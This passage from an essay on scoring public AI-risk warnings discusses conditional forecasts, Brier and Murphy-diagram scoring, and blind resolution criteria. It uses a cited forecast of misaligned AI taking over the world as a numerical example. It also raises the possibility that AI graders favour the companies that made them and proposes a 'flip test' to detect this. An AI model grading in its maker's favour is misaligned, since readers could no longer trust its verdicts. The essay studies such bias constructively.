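- the model's role, which must be a necessary or substantial cause.

A rules-first registry could publish this question now, but would have to void it if OpenAI adds the safeguards. An archive could store a vaguer version of the warning, but its grader would lack the same evidence, and might not notice that it was missing if the speaker hadn't stated the condition.

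Abaluck wants AI systems with access to companies' private research to make such forecasts, and regulators to intervene when the probabilities get too high. But if regulators stopped every release with a forecast risk above 10%, a forecaster who gave every model a 30% risk would block every release, and her forecasts would never be tested. Only forecasts at or below the threshold would be tested, so even after several years the record couldn't show whether the higher ones had been reasonable. Abaluck partly addresses this by proposing to test forecasters on more frequent events, such as release dates and benchmark results. But skill at predicting these may not carry over to catastrophes, since short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk were only weakly related in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

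### Warnings that people act on

A warning can also change the chance of the event it describes, and proper scoring functions are then no longer guaranteed to reward honesty. For example, a disaster might have a 40% chance if a regulator does nothing and a 5% chance if it acts, and the regulator might act if a trusted forecaster says 20% or more.

If she says 40%, the regulator acts and the true chance falls to 5%, so her forecast is much too high. If she says 5%, the regulator does nothing and the true chance is 40%, so her forecast is much too low. No forecast she gives will match the true chance once she has given it. Her expected Brier score is 0.17 if she says 40% and 0.36 if she says 5%. Her best score is 0.07, which she gets by saying 20%, the lowest forecast at which the regulator acts, although she doesn't believe the chance is 20% whether or not the regulator acts.

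A researcher warning a regulator about a possible disaster could honestly give two forecasts, a 40% chance if the regulator does nothing and a 5% chance if it acts. Only the forecast whose condition is met can be scored. If the warning works and the regulator acts, the 5% forecast can be scored, but the 40% forecast she used to persuade the regulator cannot. An archive that had copied only "40% chance of disaster" would probably mark it as a false alarm.

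A similar problem could affect real claims about AI timelines. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Pachocki called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily because faster progress was creating new dangers. If they do, OpenAI may well miss its 2028 goal, and a grader who ignored the reason would count this against the company. In its November update, the AI Futures Project explicitly addressed this problem for one forecast. It expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. That exception is reasonable, but someone will need to decide how much slowing down is "substantial", preferably before any slowdown happens.

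### Forecasts of catastrophe

The author of Redwood Research's post about Amodei also estimated a roughly 20% chance that misaligned AI systems would take over the world within ten years. Suppose a sceptic says 5%. One outcome would tell us very little about which of them had the better number:

| | Sceptic (5%) | Worrier (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score if it happens | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.0025 | 0.04 |

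If nothing happens, the sceptic gets the better score, though both forecasters thought this was by far the most likely result. The sceptic gave it a 95% chance and the worrier 80%, so that outcome favours the sceptic by only 95 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1. A reader who began by thinking the two numbers were equally likely to be right should now give the sceptic's a 54% chance and the worrier's 46%. There is only one such case, and reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take 18 independent ones in which nothing happened.

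A takeover would favour the more worried forecaster by 4 to 1, which is stronger evidence but still leaves a one-in-five chance that 5% was the better forecast. People might survive a takeover to record the result, but no one would be left to do so after extinction. Extinction forecasts can therefore only be scored if humanity survives, so the scores will always favour lower probabilities, with a forecast of zero scoring best.

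Betting has the same weakness, because nobody can collect after extinction. Usually, the person worried about extinction takes the money first and repays it with interest if people survive. One reader of Cotra's forecasts offered to bet up to $10,000 against short AI timelines or what they supposedly imply, but wanted terms that would benefit both sides even when each could invest their money or take out loans instead. That condition is hard to meet in a bet on extinction.

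Suppose the sceptic pays the worrier $100 now, and she repays a larger sum in ten years if humanity survives. The sceptic could invest the $100 at 5% interest and have $163 by then, so he will want at least that much. The worrier won't promise more than $163 if she can borrow at the same rate, because a bank can't collect after extinction either. Neither limit depends on how likely they think extinction is, so we can't infer their beliefs from the terms they agree on. If her bank charges 8%, she might promise up to $216, but only because she would owe the bank that much for the same loan.

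## Can rules be fixed after the claims but before the outcomes?

A registry can collect warnings about AI from interviews and essays, as an archive does, and still set its scoring rules before anyone knows whether the warnings were right. Tournaments also set their rules before the outcome is known, but most people who warn about AI in public will never enter one.

Suppose a biosecurity researcher says on a podcast on 1 October 2026 that "AI will make a serious biological attack much easier within three years". This example is invented, but many real claims are about as vague.

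### From a podcast to a grade

The registry first stores the sentence word for word, with its date, a link to the recording and the surrounding sentences. Speakers often put conditions in the surrounding sentences, as Amodei did when he described what could happen if companies ignored the risks of ASL-3 models.

Next, the registry asks the researcher what she meant and how likely she thinks the claim is to be true. She might reply that she meant people with no laboratory training and is 80% confident. The registry dates her reply and keeps the original claim alongside it, because since the podcast she may have learned something or thought of a claim less likely to be proved wrong.

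Some people volunteer this kind of precision. In jessicata's collection, the programmer Victor Taelin offers to bet that his company will have artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025, which he defines as an algorithm that can prove theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he can. jessicata could simply mark this "False". For Elon Musk's prediction that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year", jessicata chose "Mostly false" and noted that AI's uneven abilities made it difficult to evaluate.

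Someone who doesn't know the outcome, and ideally doesn't know who made the claim, then writes the resolution criteria. They have to supply whatever the claim lacks, which is often a deadline. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu discusses a November 2024 talk in which Zitron, a critic of the AI industry, called Meta "kind of a dying company". Meta's revenue grew 22% the next year, but Luu concedes that someone could still argue that Meta is dying and just hasn't died yet. Someone writing the criteria in 2024 could have ruled out that defence by asking whether Meta's revenue would be lower in 2026 than in 2024.

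The registry publishes the criteria with a date. After the deadline, a different person compares the evidence with them and gives the grade.

### Two criteria for the same claim

The writer could reasonably turn the researcher's claim into either of these:

- **Trial criterion:** by 1 October 2029, a published randomised trial finds that untrained people with an AI model complete at least twice as many steps of a harmless stand-in for making a pathogen as untrained people with only a search engine.
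- **Attack criterion:** by 1 October 2029, a biological attack kills at least 100 people, and an official investigation finds that AI gave the attackers substantial help.

Suppose that by the deadline a trial has found that people with AI complete 44% of the steps and people without it complete 20%, and nobody has carried out an attack. The claim is then true under the trial criterion and false under the attack criterion. The researcher stated 80% confidence, so her Brier score is 0.04 under the first criterion and 0.64 under the second.

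If she replied to the registry, the writer uses the meaning she gave, provided that her original words allow it. If she didn't, the writer follows a general rule that the registry has published for all claims, such as using the meaning a careful listener would have understood when the claim was made. "Easier" describes the difficulty of an attack, which can fall without anybody attempting one, so the writer should probably choose the trial criterion. Someone could object that listeners care about attacks and not about trials. The procedure doesn't refute that objection, but under it the registry has to respond before knowing whom its answer will favour.

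A registry that can't decide could use both. The research group Forethought suggests handling vague claims with a weighted average across plausible interpretations, in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025). If the writer gave the trial criterion a weight of 70% and the attack criterion 30%, the claim would get

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The registry has to publish the weights along with the criteria, because a grader who chose the weights in 2029 could produce any score from 0 to 1. It should also show the two separate grades, since a combined score of 70% doesn't mean the claim is 70% true on either reading.

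The procedure gives much of the protection against hindsight that a tournament does. But the researcher, like Brundage, made her claim without knowing the rules, so they could not have led her to make it more precise. If the registry later asks her for a probability, she will know the criteria only if the registry shows them to her first. The people who reply may also be the ones who expect to do well.

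### When the outcome is half known

Someone writing the rules after a claim can be blind to the outcome only if it is still open. Many AI risks develop gradually, so a criterion may already be met. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic had both tightened their biological safeguards in 2025, before the invented podcast, so the criterion "a leading company adopts stricter safeguards against biological misuse" would already have been met. A registry can forbid this by requiring that every criterion be unmet on the date of the claim.

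Evidence that points one way without settling the matter is harder to deal with. Suppose that when the criteria are written, well-informed people give the trial criterion an 85% chance of being met and the attack criterion 2%. A writer who knows this can almost choose the claim's grade by choosing the criterion. The registry could ask a few forecasters for these probabilities, publish them, and grade the claim under both criteria whenever the probabilities are far apart. It also helps to write the criteria within days of the claim.

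For old claims, an AI model might be able to replace the blind writer. Everyone now knows how 2025 turned out, but a model released at the start of that year was trained before those events, so it could write criteria for Brundage's claim. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) warns against trusting a model's stated knowledge cutoff. One version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and reported no knowledge of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of their meeting that month. This may have been a guess, because the press had already discussed the possibility of a visit by October. A model's release date is a safer limit, as long as nobody has since updated the instructions that come with it.

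The model would also have to work without an ordinary search engine, because later events can affect the results even when the search is limited to earlier pages. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages dated before 2020 and got results about US politics, although that date became politically famous only in 2021.

Even the choice of which claims to send can reveal the outcome to the person writing the scoring criteria. If a registry asked for criteria only when a claim had become controversial, the writer could infer that something had happened. The registry could avoid this by sending the writer every claim from a given period, including the forgotten ones.

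### Changing a verdict or a rule

Evidence about a claim can arrive after its deadline, so a registry needs a way to change grades without reopening every argument. It can publish the conditions for changing a grade in advance, as the 2026 scorecard of *Situational Awareness* does. The scorecard's only "wrong" verdict, on the prediction that open-source AI would fade, returns to "open" if open models fall more than about 18 months behind the best proprietary ones for two generations in a row.

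This condition is specific enough for an outsider to check. But the scorecard put the gap at three to six months, so that gap would have to at least triple before the verdict changed. Anyone who sets such a condition after giving a grade can make the grade almost impossible to overturn.

For the biological claim, the registry might state that it will change a grade of "false" to "true" if a trial published by the end of 2031 meets the criterion using a model released before the deadline. It should also state what would change "true" to "false", such as the journal retracting the trial. Otherwise, grades could change only from "false" to "true".

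Sometimes the rules have to change, and a dated log lets readers see when they did. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' cybersecurity, regularly adjusts its formula. Its *What is a scoring recalibration?* describes a change that took effect on 20 May 2026. The company notifies customers beforehand and shows the projected change in each score. A registry that did the same would let people object before a change, but its staff would also know whom the change would help. Readers would still have to judge whether the reason for the change was good, as they do with declared changes in clinical trials.

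A log is also hard to use if several things change at once. The fact-checking platform Lenz had five AI models grade 1,000 claims. At least one model dissented, or no majority formed, on 67% of them, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), the next version of the study. In that version the figure was 63%, but Lenz had also replaced most of the models and moved from four possible verdicts to five, so the cause of the drop is unclear. A registry could isolate the effect of new rules by grading one batch of claims under both the old rules and the new ones.

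### Asking several graders

Even with criteria fixed in advance, graders can disagree about whether the evidence meets them. On the biological claim, for example, one grader might count a trial whose participants included biology students, while another might exclude it because they don't consider those students untrained. A registry can have several people grade each claim separately and report how often they agree.

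The raw rate of agreement can be misleading. If two graders each mark 80% of claims false at random, they will agree on

0.8² + 0.2² = 68%

of them. An agreement rate of 80% would therefore be only a modest improvement on chance.

Graders can also agree because they share blind spots. In the first version of Lenz's study, pairs of models chose the same verdict for 53% to 75% of claims. Lenz notes that the pair that agreed most often was the same Gemini model with and without a search tool. Human graders who all read the same AI forums might share blind spots too.

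Letting graders discuss their disagreements can make them less accurate. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, had three AI models decide the outcomes of 1,189 questions from the prediction market Kalshi. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by the models' confidence was right 83.4%. When the models debated before answering, accuracy fell to about 76%, because models that had been right switched to the wrong answers of confident ones. People may behave differently, but collecting everyone's verdict before they talk takes little effort.

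### Comparing forecasters under every proper score

A registry that didn't choose a scoring function in advance can show results under several. For yes-or-no events, it can compare two forecasters under every proper scoring function at once with a Murphy diagram, a chart described in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015).

The diagram assumes that people use the forecast to decide whether to take a precaution. Each person takes it if the forecast risk is above some threshold θ, which depends on how much the precaution costs compared with the damage it would prevent. A needless precaution counts as a loss of θ, a missed danger as a loss of 1 − θ, and a correct decision as zero. The diagram shows each forecaster's average loss at every threshold from 0 to 1. Every proper scoring function is a weighted average of these losses, so a forecaster who does at least as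 well as another at every threshold also does at least as well under every proper scoring function.

The sceptic (1% for each of ten dangers) and the worrier (30% for each) show how this works, again with one danger coming true.

| Take precautions if the risk is above | Sceptic's average loss | Worrier's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.095 | 0.045 |
| 20% | 0.080 | 0.180 |
| 50% | 0.050 | 0.050 |

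The worrier is the better guide for thresholds between 1% and 10%, and the sceptic is better between 10% and 30%. Below 1% and above 30%, both forecasts lead to the same decisions. The two scores ranked them differently because the Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the logarithmic score gives extra weight to those near 0 and 1, including the low thresholds where the worrier does better.

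This is more useful than reporting only that the winner depends on the formula. Someone considering a cheap precaution against an AI-assisted biological attack, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would have a low threshold and should look mainly at the left side of the diagram. Someone considering a ban on new models would probably have a higher threshold.

But the diagrams often don't show which of two forecasters is better. Ehm and colleagues tried the method on artificial data for ten forecasters and 21 events, and it ranked only three of the 45 possible pairs. *Murphy Diagrams* (2017), which applies the method to forecasts of financial losses, acknowledges that inconclusive results may be undesirable when someone has to make a decision. Ehm and colleagues think that organisers should disclose the scoring function if they plan to compensate forecasters. The diagrams are mainly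 useful when nobody is competing for a prize, as in an archive.

### Fixing the grader instead of the criteria

Precise criteria can produce absurd results. One prediction market took bets on when a US government shutdown would end, using a federal agency's website to determine the date. The president signed the funding bill on 12 November 2025, but the agency didn't update its site until the next day, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost their bets.

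In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, Andrew Hall, a Stanford political economist who advises technology companies and blockchain projects, proposes using an AI model as the judge. He would specify the exact model version, prompt and permitted sources when a question opens, so that traders could inspect them before betting. Hall accepts that the model would make mistakes, but argues that predictable mistakes are tolerable because traders can allow for them.

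A registry could do the same for the biological claim by naming the model that will read the podcast transcript and the evidence on 1 October 2029. This prevents anyone from choosing a convenient grader later, but the grade still depends on how the model interprets "much easier". The registry could check this beforehand by testing the model on imaginary outcomes. If the model grades the claim "true" when given a successful trial and no attack, it is in effect using the trial criterion, and the registry can publish that.

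The company that made the AI model might also withdraw it within the three years to 2029, so the registry would need a model whose files it can keep. A fixed model can still give a wrong answer if its sources are wrong. Hall describes a market on territory in Ukraine that relied on an online map, which someone allegedly edited to change the result.

### How well AI models grade

AI graders are attractive mainly because grading by hand takes so long. For *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, an expert forecaster needed 13 minutes on average to check each question, even with AI assistance. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt (2026) graded 2,218 claims from one AI sceptic's posts. At 13 minutes each, grading these would take a person about 480 hours. Forethought estimates that an AI could assess someone's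 track record for between a few cents and hundreds of dollars.

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation* comes closest to testing rules fixed after the claims but before the outcomes. In autumn 2025, AI agents wrote 1,499 questions with precise criteria about events later that year, and other agents decided the outcomes in January 2026. An expert checked 100 of them and found four errors. Three of the 100 should have been void because the required data didn't exist, and the system detected only one of these. The main grading model would not have voided any of the 1,499, which is worrying for AI risk claims because the evidence needed to grade them often never appears.

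The system also had an advantage over an archive because it could be selective. It drafted 14,073 questions and kept about one in nine, discarding those that seemed ambiguous, hard to check or otherwise poor. An archive that discarded eight out of nine public warnings would be left with an unrepresentative sample.

In Kota's study, the three models all agreed with high confidence on 47% of the questions, and they were correct on 97.9% of those. This implies that the weighted vote was correct on only 71% of the rest. Accuracy was below 67% on questions about companies, which matter for AI risk, although there were only 50 of them. Kota included small and older models, so current ones would probably do better. It is still sensible for people to decide the cases where the models disagree, as Kota proposes.

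Better models may not make criteria much easier to write. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) tested models on questions from the prediction market Polymarket in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* On 259 disputed questions, the best three models agreed with the final ruling 88–90% of the time. But when the models saw only a question's rules and dates, the best one correctly predicted whether users would dispute it just 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from later events and conflicting reports. That may be too strong, since the models could just be bad at spotting ambiguous wording, but the result suggests that a blind writer won't foresee every problem.

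Agreeing with a ruling also doesn't make an answer correct. In one disputed prediction market, people bet more than $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit. The ruling was No, although several news outlets had described his outfit as a suit.

An attempt to automate Arb's study of the science-fiction writers had promising early results. One reader, asked what would make such a project convincing, wanted to look up the exact wording of the statements, or at least of a large random sample. Another wanted the project to choose people at random, since anyone can make a group look bad by picking its worst forecaster. To address these concerns, a registry that uses AI graders would still need to publish its claims and explain how it chose them.

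### When a laboratory's model grades the laboratory

davegoldblatt's analysis used Claude and ChatGPT, both made by AI companies, to grade claims by Gary Marcus, a sceptic who often criticises such companies. The models rated Marcus more right than wrong on the claims that could be checked. Claude also gave Amodei's prediction about code an F. Neither case suggests that the models protect their makers, but neither rules it out, because nobody knows what grades a neutral grader would have given. The models also extracted Marcus's claims, so any bias could have affected which claims were included.

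Forethought proposes a "flip test" for such bias. The tester gives a model two versions of a case that differ only in the organisation involved, and checks whether the model favours its maker. For example, Claude could grade a broken safety promise by Anthropic and an identical one by OpenAI. The test works best with invented cases, since a model may recognise a real case and mark the altered version wrong simply because it didn't happen.

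When a claim concerns one laboratory, a registry can grade it with another company's model, though competitors may have the opposite bias. Switching models doesn't help with the claim about biological attacks, because a verdict of "true" would reflect on every company that makes a leading model. For claims like this, the registry could use models from several companies to collect evidence and leave the grade to people with no stake in any of those companies.
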